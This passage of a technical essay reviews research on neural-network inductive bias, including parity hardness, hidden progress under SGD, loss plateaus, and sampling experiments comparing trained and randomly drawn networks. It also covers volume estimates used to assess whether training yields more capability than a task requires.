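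*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) replaced these upper bounds with direct estimates for two narrower spaces. One contained smooth functions built from a standard kernel (a formula for how similar two inputs are). The other contained nine-layer neural networks trained from different starting weights. The researchers measured the networks' errors on new data, fitted a curve to the spread of errors, and used it to estimate how rare a low error would be.

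| Task | 2023 upper bound (bits) | Kernel functions (bits) | Neural networks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4.41 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| New characters from one example (Omniglot) | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

For handwritten digits, the two extremes differ by 14 orders of magnitude. Part of the difference comes from replacing a bound with an estimate, but the choice of space also matters.

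The neural-network figures have their own problems. They describe networks after gradient descent instead of random draws from the prior, and 37.6 bits means one network in about 200 billion, far too rare for the researchers to sample. The figures also depend on the target error. When Boopathy and colleagues set the target to the error of an ordinary fully connected network on handwritten digits, the requirement was zero bits, because typical networks in their sample already did at least that well on new data. Only a lower error required any bits.

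### Parity: easy to describe, hard to find

Even when the data contain enough information, training may not find the solution. The standard example is parity, which earlier sections described as simple but rare under some priors. Suppose each input is a string of n bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of k particular bits are on. The learner doesn't know which k bits matter.

With n = 50, there are 19,600 candidates when k = 3 and about 10¹⁰ when k = 10, so identifying the right one takes 14.3 and 33.3 bits of information respectively. Each labelled example supplies up to one bit, so a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the answer in both cases. The answer can also be computed efficiently. Each example gives a linear equation about which input bits matter, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to solve the equations by the elimination method taught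 in school algebra.

Gradient descent struggles to learn parity because a partial solution doesn't improve the score. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, and a network has learned the parity of bits 1 and 2. It is right when bit 3 is off and wrong when bit 3 is on, so on uniformly random inputs it is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing.

The problem affects every function the network might try, not just other parities. If each correct answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1, the average score is the correlation between the network and the parity. For any fixed yes-or-no function, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to 1. With 10¹⁰ candidates, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 10⁻¹⁰, and a typical correlation is at most about 0.00001. A network with that correlation is right 50.0005% of the time. For k = 3, the figure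 is about 50.4%, which is much easier to distinguish from chance.

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, turned this into theorems. They define the *cross-predictability* of a family of functions as the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from it at random. For parities on any subset of n bits it is 2⁻ⁿ. One theorem concerns gradient descent that uses the average gradient over all possible inputs, with a little random noise added at each step. For large enough n, it can't learn a random parity with an accuracy above 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) if all of the following hold:

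- The size of the network grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Training takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, with a learning rate of at most 2^(n/10).
- The procedure cuts off gradients larger than 2^(n/10).
- The noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10).

When n is 1,000, 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰, so these conditions allow an extremely long run with very little noise. The theorem also covers any starting weights, as long as the programmer chooses them before knowing which parity is the target. Noise matters because the gradients for different inputs nearly cancel, and even a tiny amount of noise hides what is left.

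Other theorems in the paper cover SGD, which uses one example at a time, but need stronger conditions. One requires the weights to be stored with limited precision and each step to change only a few of them. Another requires bounded gradients and random noise in both the starting weights and the updates.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD on single examples can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn, including parities, even with some noise. The proof relies on choosing starting weights that make the network simulate the other algorithm. Nobody would train a network this way, since running the algorithm directly would be easier. But the result rules out any general claim that neural networks trained by SGD can't learn a function that other efficient methods can.

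Training does struggle from more ordinary starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution. Such a network needs only k + 1 hidden units to express a parity on k bits, but they proved that noisy gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in k to make any real progress. Their theorem applies to each particular parity, including the parity of all the bits, whereas the older results showed only that some parity or a typical parity is hard. Because the constants are loose, the guarantee begins only at hundreds of bits, although networks fail in practice on much smaller parities.

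Abbe and Sandon give an example of such a failure. They made images from a grid of 169 squares, coloured each square black or white at random, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd. A network with three hidden layers learned all 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, even though the 1,000 examples were more than enough to solve for the rule by elimination. The network learned no more than its training score required, as the surplus argument predicts, but this was because it could not find the rule by following the gradient.

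### Progress that the loss does not show

Gradient descent does find parities when k, the number of bits in the parity, is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of n, where n was 10, 20 or 30. In their main experiments, for every combination of network, batch size, starting distribution and loss function, there was at least one of four learning rates with which SGD solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the slowest growth possible for any method of this kind when there is noise.

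For most of a typical run, the loss barely moved and the network seemed to be guessing. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 100%. One might suspect that SGD was wandering at random until it stumbled on the answer, but several observations contradict this:

- A random search sometimes gets lucky at once. In a million runs, SGD never finished close to the start.
- The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights, and hardly at all on which examples came up.
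- A wider network should speed up a random search, since it tries more things in parallel. Beyond a certain width, extra units made little difference.

Barak and colleagues found the mechanism in the gradient. If the label is the parity of three bits, multiplying it by one of those bits gives the parity of the other two, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a parity of four. The gradient on each of a unit's incoming weights measures how well the unit's response correlates with the product of the label and that weight's bit. This correlation is usually slightly larger for a parity of fewer bits, so the weights on the relevant bits grow slightly faster from the beginning, long before they improve the network's answers.

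For one simple starting point, the number of examples needed to detect the difference grows roughly as n^(k−1). Ignoring constants, three bits out of 50 require 2,500 examples, and each further bit multiplies that number by 50. The mechanism therefore works well for small k but becomes impractical for large k, which fits the theorems.

During the flat period, the largest change in any weight rises steadily even though the loss does not fall. A network can therefore contain most of the machinery for an ability before its score improves. This partial machinery is not yet surplus capability, because it can't solve the problem, but a flat loss curve is still poor evidence that training has reached its limit.

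### Why training stalls

Gradient descent can fail to find a good network efficiently even when it could get there without the loss ever rising. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tree tensor networks, which combine signals by multiplication at each branch of a tree. These models can represent every parity, so gradient descent can't learn all of their possible targets efficiently. Yet for any target that the model can represent exactly, every local minimum is a global minimum, if we exclude solutions with larger weights than they need. From any imperfect setting of the weights, there is a path to a better one along which the loss never rises.

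But part of the path can be almost perfectly flat. For a parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues proved that a half-learned solution sits on a plateau, where moving a small distance r can lower the loss by only about r^(n/2). With 20 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹⁰. They suspect that other hard targets produce plateaus in a similar way, but have proved it only for parity in these simplified models.

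Training can also stall because of noise. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that when developers pre-train a language model for a long time and then suddenly reduce the learning rate, the loss drops sharply within hundreds or thousands of steps. The essay attributes this to random variation between batches, which had kept the weights bouncing around above narrow valleys in the loss until smaller steps let them descend. If so, where training stalls depends partly on its settings, and a developer can often change it.

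Plateaus and noise could both make training stall as early as premise 4 requires, but neither depends much on the volume of parameter space that the better networks occupy. Training may fail to reach even a very large region of better networks if it lies beyond a plateau.

### Low-hanging fruit

Unlike parity, most tasks can be learned in steps. Abbe and Sandon give the example of recognising the objects in a photograph. The objects are correlated with whether the photograph was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left corner is sky blue. A randomly initialised network is likely to respond to that corner to some extent, so training can build on that response, and each feature the network learns makes the next one easier to learn.

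Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery call the resulting preference the "low-hanging fruit prior". At each stage, training finds the partial solution that lowers the loss most easily and builds on it instead of starting again. They compare a two-part algorithm with one that works only as a whole. Each of the two parts needs 10 correct parameters and lowers the loss by itself. The indivisible algorithm needs 15 correct parameters and reaches the same loss as the two-part algorithm.

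If each parameter takes one bit, the indivisible algorithm has a volume of 2⁻¹⁵ and the two-part one 2⁻²⁰, so a random draw is 32 times as likely to produce the indivisible one. But a search that can keep the first part while it looks for the second favours the two-part algorithm, because it needs only about 2,048 guesses to find it, compared with 32,768 for the indivisible one. Gradient descent doesn't guess, though, and Vaintrob and Panickssery point out that the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how easily it finds an algorithm.

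The researchers predicted that when a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, a network will tend to learn both. To test this, they combined images of handwritten digits with small background patterns, so that the digit and the pattern in each image always had the same label. Either one was enough to classify the image. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. When the researchers moved the weights in a direction that disabled its ability to read the patterns but preserved its ability to read the digits, the network could still classify images almost perfectly from the digits alone.

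A network that reads both digits and patterns is more capable than one that reads only one of them, since it can cope when either is missing. The second ability also helped to lower the loss, even though either alone would have given the right label, because two sources of evidence allow more confident answers than one. Disabling one reader noticeably raised the loss on the combined images, though by much less than it raised the loss on that reader's own task.

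Vaintrob and Panickssery's result looks different from the experiment by Teney and colleagues in which networks with a strong preference for simplicity used a band of colour and ignored the digit. This may be because a band of colour is much easier to learn than a digit, whereas Vaintrob and Panickssery matched the difficulty of their two tasks. Once a network can classify nearly every image by colour, learning digits can reduce the loss only slightly.

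Vaintrob and Panickssery also looked at a small transformer that learns addition on a clock. It learns several versions of the angle method, each with a different value of k in the formula. If the network learned each version independently, the versions should have appeared one at a time, at random intervals. Often two or three appeared at almost the same time, which Vaintrob and Panickssery admit complicates their account.

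### Which abilities training can reach

These limits generally keep a network below the best its weights could express, but they don't stop it at the level the task requires. This is because training has trouble producing abilities that are useless until complete, whether or not the task requires them, but readily produces abilities that help a little at every stage, even when the network already gives the right answers.

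Adding by carrying is probably of the second kind. A network that has learned only how the last digits combine gets the last digit of every sum right, which lowers its loss. It can then learn the next column, and each column lowers the loss before the network has learned the rest, so training doesn't have to find the complete method in one step.

It is harder to say whether training can find a general problem-solver. If one needed a model of the world, a way to generate plans and a way to compare them, and none of these helped without the others, gradient descent might never find it, however short its description or large its volume. In a language model, though, knowledge of the world improves text prediction long before the model can plan. Vaintrob and Panickssery expect networks to tend to learn many shallow mechanisms that work in parallel, but they don't think this caps what networks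 can do, since later mechanisms can build on the outputs of earlier ones.

This makes premises 1 and 4 harder to reconcile. The more the path of training explains why highly capable networks are out of reach, the less reason we have to treat the trained network as a random draw.

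## Sampling experiments: does training behave like a random draw?

Premise 1, which treats the trained network as a random draw from among those that score well enough, needs a direct test. One could train many networks, draw many others from the prior, keep the random ones that fit the training data, and compare the two groups. But hardly any random network fits the data, so researchers have had to use approximations, tiny training sets, or very simple networks.

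### Counting what SGD finds

The main evidence for premise 1 comes from Ard Louis's group at Oxford. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from the standard MNIST collection. Each network had two hidden layers and about 1.9 million weights. The researchers tested the networks on the same 100 new images and counted two networks as computing the same function if they labelled all 100 alike. Those images can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways, and a network this size could produce any of them while still fitting the training data.

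To see how often SGD reaches each function, the researchers trained a million networks from different random starting weights and stopped each one once it labelled every training image correctly. They couldn't measure the corresponding frequencies for random networks by drawing weights at random, because practically no random network labels all 10,000 training images correctly. Instead they used a *Gaussian process*. As the layers of a random network get wider, the joint distribution of its outputs on any set of images approaches a many-dimensional bell curve. An exact formula conditions this bell curve on the training data, so the researchers could draw a million labellings from the posterior of an infinitely wide network.

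The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the total under both methods, whereas a million draws would almost certainly all be different if all 10³⁰ labellings were equally likely. The probabilities of these common labellings under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. On average, the trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong and the posterior draws 1.61%.

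The agreement held, with more scatter, for several variants of SGD and for other two-class tasks, such as sorting photographs of clothing and judging whether film reviews were positive. The agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

The researchers offer a heuristic explanation for why SGD, which follows slopes, should resemble a random draw. SGD's chance of reaching a function depends on how many starting points lead to it. The size of that set of starting points, the function's *basin of attraction*, need not match the function's volume. But the volumes in this experiment can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so even if one basin is a thousand times larger than its function's volume would suggest, SGD will still usually reach one of the functions with the largest volumes.

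This explanation implies that the agreement should weaken when the volumes are less unequal, and it did. When the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, the trained networks got 13.4% of the test images wrong, against 5.8% for the posterior draws. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

The optimiser's settings also affected the error. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 images to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the prior was the same. Quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%.

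### The Gaussian-process objection

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. This is a serious problem for conclusions about capability, because an infinitely wide network of this kind predicts from a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are, and its hidden layers don't learn new features from the data. A general method, such as adding by carrying, would presumably depend on learned features. The study that uses the approximation therefore compares SGD with a kind of random draw that leaves out much of what would produce surplus capability.

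Mingard and colleagues can reply that their layers were wide and that earlier work found Gaussian processes accurate for the *prior* of finite networks. But they also mention a study by Wenzel and colleagues that sampled finite networks and found larger differences between SGD and the posterior.

The tasks were also easy, so some agreement is unsurprising. Only 166,751 of the 10³⁰ labellings contain three errors or fewer, so any two accurate methods will mostly produce labellings from this small set. The researchers also found that some images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a whole labelling is then roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, and much of the agreement arises because both methods tend to get the same images wrong. The agreement still supports premise 1, but less strongly than a match across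 10³⁰ functions might suggest.

### Drawing real networks at random

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by running guess-and-check. They used a version of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, with over 10,000 weights. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept only networks that classified every training image correctly. The task was to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit, or two kinds of object in small photographs, given 2 to 32 training examples.

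The method can't handle much more data than that. Someone who labels images by tossing a coin gets all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts, and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes instead of two, guessing 30 labels correctly would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Random networks don't behave exactly like coin tosses, but the number that must be sampled also grows exponentially with the number of images.

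The random networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Fitting the training data doesn't guarantee this, because the same architecture can label every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. The researchers therefore proposed the *volume hypothesis*: among weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more volume than those that don't. If so, neural networks succeed mostly because of their architecture, and SGD adds little.

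However, this comparison of SGD with guess-and-check included only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to a standard size. *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk, notes in its slides that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most of the random networks had higher losses. Which comparison is right depends on how one defines "score well enough" in premise 1. If it means getting every training example right, the unrestricted comparison is the relevant one, and SGD doesn't resemble a random draw.

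For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other methods that need no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and another tries random points near the best network found so far. These methods also did about as well as SGD on new data. They acknowledge that this result doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search that builds on its earlier successes is not a random draw.

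### Separating SGD from the architecture

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 networks for each method. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD classified 83.6% of new images correctly and guess-and-check 82.8%, much as Chiang's group had found. With the smaller starting weights that programmers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check did no better than before.

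This is because large starting weights stop SGD early. With two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's. If the weights are large, z might reach 20 almost as soon as the network gets the example right. The loss is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the gradient is tiny and the weights hardly move. With smaller weights, SGD keeps widening the gap between the scores. Guess-and-check isn't affected, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten multiplies both scores by ten, so the same answer still has the higher score.

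Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, yet SGD improved nearly all of them on new images. They ended up about as good as networks trained in the usual way. So the better networks take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data, but SGD still reaches them.

Both methods produced networks with perfect training scores, but the random networks got about 17% of new images wrong and the trained ones less than 4%. Training here produced more unrequired ability than a random draw would have, so premise 1 fails in a way that weakens the surplus argument.

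The researchers varied the size of three kinds of network to separate the effects of architecture and optimiser. They reasoned that a change in guess-and-check's results must come from the architecture, and a change that appears only under SGD from SGD. Wider networks did better under SGD, but guess-and-check's accuracy and the chance that a random network would fit the data stayed about the same. Deeper random networks were less likely to fit the data, and those that fit it did worse on new images. SGD's results also stayed the same or got worse with depth, so the researchers attribute this to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they suspect that it would help random networks too if there were enough data to test this.

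Chiang's group concluded that width helps guess-and-check, but that result depends on how one rescales the loss. When Peleg and Hein instead used a rescaling based on how sharply a network's output responds to its input, random networks with equal loss got worse as width increased. Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which doesn't depend on the rescaling.

SGD didn't find the best available networks either. Even the narrowest network did well on new images when trained on 400, so weights that generalize well existed, but SGD didn't converge to them with far fewer training images.

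### A case where theory settles the question

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that guess-and-check can do much worse than gradient descent on a problem simple enough to analyze exactly. A learner has to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. In the experiments, the table was 5 by 5 and had *rank one*, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row. The learner saw 15 weighted sums of the 25 entries. Nine numbers are enough to specify a rank-one table of this size, so 15 sums are normally enough to identify the hidden table among rank-one tables. But many tables of higher rank also fit the 15 sums, and they give different values for the ten independent sums the learner hasn't seen.

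The learner represents the table as a product of matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, where d is the depth and k, the size of the inner matrices, is the width. This is a neural network with no nonlinear steps, though one of the theorems also allows certain nonlinear functions between the matrices.

That theorem concerns width. For any fixed pass marks on the training and test losses,

P(low test loss | low training loss) − P(low test loss) → 0 as k → ∞.

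In a very wide network, requiring a good training score does not improve the odds of a good test score, so guess-and-check is no better than drawing one network at random. Each entry of the table is a sum of many small random contributions. As the width grows, the entries behave more and more like independent draws from a bell curve, so knowing 15 of them doesn't help predict the other ten.

Gradient descent doesn't have this problem. An earlier theorem shows that, for two matrices with no nonlinear function between them and with suitable measurements, gradient descent from small enough starting weights will almost certainly come close to the hidden table at any width. In this case premise 1 is provably false, and training again produces the more capable solution.

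The other theorem gives the opposite result for depth. As the number of matrices grows, the chance that guess-and-check finds a solution with a high test loss falls roughly as 1/d. Multiplying random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If each matrix stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as the next, the ratio would be about 58 after ten matrices and about 190,000 after 30. The product of many random matrices is therefore almost always close to rank one, which is exactly what the hidden table requires. (For a table of rank three, the same preference would presumably be a handicap.)

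The width theorem requires a fixed pass mark, so guess-and-check might still work at every width if the pass mark were strict enough. The depth theorem assumes a rank-one table, no nonlinear functions and rescaled weights. But the experiments, with up to ten matrices, showed the same pattern, including for one common nonlinear function that the theorems don't cover.

For ordinary ReLU networks there is a more favourable theorem. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered weights drawn uniformly from those that fit the data, and proved that such networks do well on new examples if a much smaller network could explain the data. The reason is that the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways. If the large network has width W and depth D, and the small one has width w and depth d, the chance of a wrong output on a new example is at most about

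w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is the number of examples. For a small network of width 5 and depth 3 inside one of width 100 and depth 10, the numerator is 15,000, so the bound is about 1% with 1.5 million examples. The large network has about 100,000 weights.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about wide matrix products. The bound grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed amount of data it eventually exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The two results also use different priors and different kinds of network. Madhow and Wang show that random draws can have surplus capability. Their networks only had to fit the training examples, but nearly all the networks also handle new examples when there are enough training examples and a small explanation exists.

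### Larger training sets

By 2026 the experiments seemed to conflict. In Peleg and Hein's tests, random networks did worse than networks trained with SGD. Other researchers used larger training sets and sampling methods from molecular physics, and often found that random networks did as well or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference.

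They studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and trained them to sort images into ten classes. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to count the networks at each level of accuracy. It moves between possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the higher the estimate, the less likely the algorithm is to return, which pushes it towards rare combinations. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took 645 hours.

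The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network in per cent. For random draws, it gives the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. Full-batch gradient descent uses every training image at each step.

| Training images | Digits: random draw | Digits: SGD | Digits: full batch | Clothing: random draw | Clothing: SGD | Clothing: full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
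| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. Across three architectures and both sets of images, SGD was ahead of random networks by 17 to 27 percentage points with 30 training images and by 7 to 12 with 600. With more data, nearly all the random networks that fit the training images were also about as accurate as one another on new images.

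But the trend is less clear than the summary suggests. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead shrank in three of the six cases and grew slightly in the other three. The trend also depends on the measure. With 30 images of digits, random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 they made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell. These results don't show that the gap would close with more data.

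Another limitation is that the weights can take only two values. Gradient descent can't make small changes to such weights, so the researchers used a method that adjusts ordinary weights and runs the network using only their signs. This method's biases may differ from those of normal training.

Random draws sometimes do better than trained networks. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares grokking to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass instead of forming a crystal. On this account, gradient training first gets stuck in the memorising solution, even though typical weights with the same training loss do better on new examples. A network that has only memorised its data may therefore have less surplus capability than its volume would suggest.

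### Does equal accuracy mean equal capability?

Sampling experiments can show whether trained and random networks do about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. On small problems they often do, especially with plenty of clean data. Doing well on such examples is a modest kind of surplus capability, and both random and trained networks can have it.

The surplus argument needs much more than a rough match between training and a random draw, because it relies on premise 1 to rule out very rare outcomes. Suppose a much more capable network has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the posterior. Suppose also that training behaves exactly like a random draw in 999 runs out of 1,000, and that one in 100 of the remaining runs produces the more capable network. Training then produces that network with a probability of one in 100,000, which is 10²⁵ times its probability under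 the posterior. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, 2.3% of SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among a million posterior draws. Most of these were probably unusual patterns of error, but the figure shows how much room there is for exceptions.

Sampling more networks would not easily fix this. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of networks needed, so a test with 200 images instead of 100 would take about a trillion trained networks. The test also won't reveal any ability it doesn't require.

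*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports another difference that may not show up in test accuracy until the networks are trained further. It compared networks sampled at random with networks trained by AdamW, a variant of SGD with weight decay, on modular arithmetic. After both kinds were made to memorise new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%.

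Nobody can sample a large language model from its initial prior in this way. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) instead made small random changes to the weights of trained models with up to 32 billion weights. In larger models, a larger share of these changes improved the score on a given task, though the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. For an arithmetic puzzle, they made 5,000 altered copies of a 7-billion-weight model, kept the best ones and chose each answer by a vote among them. This method was competitive with standard reinforcement learning, although some of the gains across their tests came from better formatting.

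This gain also required very little selection, since picking the best of 5,000 copies supplies only about 12 bits. But the experiment starts from weights that gradient descent had already found, so it can't test premise 1, that those weights are typical of all the weights that would have reached the same training loss.

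## Measurements: how rare trained networks are in parameter space

Researchers can estimate the probability of drawing a trained language model at random from its initial prior, even though that probability is too small for anyone to draw one in practice. They have measured how large a region around a trained network's weights performs similarly, how many random directions training needs to succeed, and how often a random change to a trained network improves it.

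### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that a draw from the initial prior would behave almost exactly like one particular trained network. They measured differences in behaviour by *KL divergence*, the average extra loss from using the drawn network's predictions when the answers follow the trained network's predictions. Their usual limit was 0.01 nats, which is about the divergence between a 50:50 prediction and a 57:43 one. The trained network's neighbourhood contains every setting of the weights for which the divergence stays within the limit all along the straight line from the trained weights to that setting.

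To estimate the neighbourhood's size, they picked at least 100 random directions and searched along each for the distance r at which the divergence reached the limit. In n dimensions, the neighbourhood's volume is the average of rⁿ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. They also weighted each point by the bell-curve prior, which turns the volume into a probability and keeps it finite.

The estimate is almost always too low. For example, a neighbourhood might be shaped like a stretched ball in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half. Nearly every random direction points partly along the short axes and meets the boundary about 1.4 from the centre, but a round ball with the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2. Volume grows with the 1,000th power of the radius, so a typical sample is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵⁰. Nearly all of the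 true average comes from very rare directions, which a few hundred samples will miss.

A large overestimate is very unlikely. A quantity that is never negative exceeds its average by a factor of 10^m with a probability of at most 10^(−m), so the estimate has at most one chance in 10^100 of being 100 orders of magnitude too high. Even an error that large would hardly matter, because individual samples vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the result as a lower bound, and when two versions of the method disagree, they trust the higher figure.

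Scherlis and Belrose used gradient information to raise the bound. The Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, and this average is small for weights that hardly affect the loss. Scherlis and Belrose sampled directions that mostly change those weights more often, then corrected the formula for the uneven sampling. Their estimates were clearly larger, though they don't know how close these are to the true values.

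For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits of selection. That is 39 bits per weight. Computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits, so either the estimate is much too low or many of the trained weights lie far in the tails of the prior. The volume dropped quickly early in training and then shrank smoothly, so the number of bits rose as the model learned.

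The 1.2 billion bits measure how rare it is for a network to share all of this model's predictions, including its mistakes. A great many other networks could have the same training score, so the figure doesn't show that good networks are rare. Similarly, every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that had a probability of only about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷.

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the limit on divergence. The volume shrank roughly as the limit to the power n/2, as if every weight mattered, whereas Urdshals and colleagues had estimated learning coefficients only in the hundreds for Pythia models. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from their use of divergence instead of loss, or from the prior. But their method makes an exponent near n/2 hard to avoid. Along almost any straight line from the trained weights, the divergence at first rises as the square of the distance.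 The distance r at which it reaches the limit is then proportional to the square root of the limit, and rⁿ to the limit to the power n/2. This measurement is therefore weak evidence about how fast the volume of low-loss networks shrinks.

### Do better networks have more room?

Comparing the volumes of two networks with similar training scores is more informative than looking at either volume alone. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers, each with 3.4 million weights, on small photographs, and rewarded one of them for failing on a separate set of images. That network still fitted its training data but did worse on new images, and it ended with the smaller volume. Its volume had been larger for much of training, and fell below the other's at about the time its performance on new images began to worsen. So the network with more surplus capability ended with the larger volume, contrary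 to premise 2.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the opposite when they compared ordinary networks trained on different amounts of data. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. All the networks fitted the 1% sample, but those trained on more data were much more accurate on new images. The researchers then measured the region around each network in which the loss on the 1% sample stayed below 0.1. The networks trained only on that sample had by far the largest regions.

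Premise 2 holds here, and it explains why training on 600 digit images never produces the weights that classify digits extremely well, even though those weights also fit the 600 images. In the digit and photograph experiments, extra training examples shrank the volume whether their labels were right or wrong, although wrong labels shrank it more. This would reconcile the two studies if almost anything further that a network learns reduces its volume, and learning to fail reduces it more than learning to succeed.

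Some experiments on modular arithmetic were exceptions. In these, networks trained on more examples had larger volumes, as one would expect if a general method takes up more of parameter space than a table of answers. But the volume around a network fell steadily as it grokked. Fan and colleagues also used the plain estimate, without the gradient correction, and measured one neighbourhood at a time. Enough small neighbourhoods of one kind can have a larger total volume than a few big ones of another.

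### Two volume hypotheses

Even exact volumes would predict the outcome of training only if training tends to reach regions of parameter space with larger volume. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of this idea. The *strong* volume hypothesis is that training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior, which is the strictest form of premise 1. They think this is probably false for real networks.

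A bowl-shaped loss with two weights, ½(w₁² + 10w₂²), shows the problem. A Bayesian posterior spreads √10 (about 3.2) times as far along the shallow direction, w₁, as along the steep one, w₂. Gradient descent with small steps shrinks w₁ in proportion to e^(−t) and w₂ in proportion to e^(−10t), where t is the training time. If both weights start with the same spread, then at t = 1 the spread along w₁ is e⁹ (about 8,100) times the spread along w₂. Random noise during training can restore the Bayesian proportions, but only if it is equally strong in every direction. In real training, it tends to be stronger in steep directions.

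The *basin* volume hypothesis allows for such distortions within a low-loss region. It requires only that the chance of ending up in a region be proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood that contains it. Scherlis and Belrose consider this more realistic. It would be enough for the surplus argument if networks with different capabilities lie in different regions. Their measurements are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it directly, because they show how much volume a network occupies rather than how often training ends there. They suggest testing it directly by estimating the volume of the starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour.

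### Training in a few random directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, avoided estimating volumes. They chose random starting weights θ₀ and d random directions, and let training adjust only how far to move along each direction. The weights are then

θ = θ₀ + Px,

where the columns of the fixed matrix P are the random directions and x is a list of d adjustable numbers. They raised d until training succeeded.

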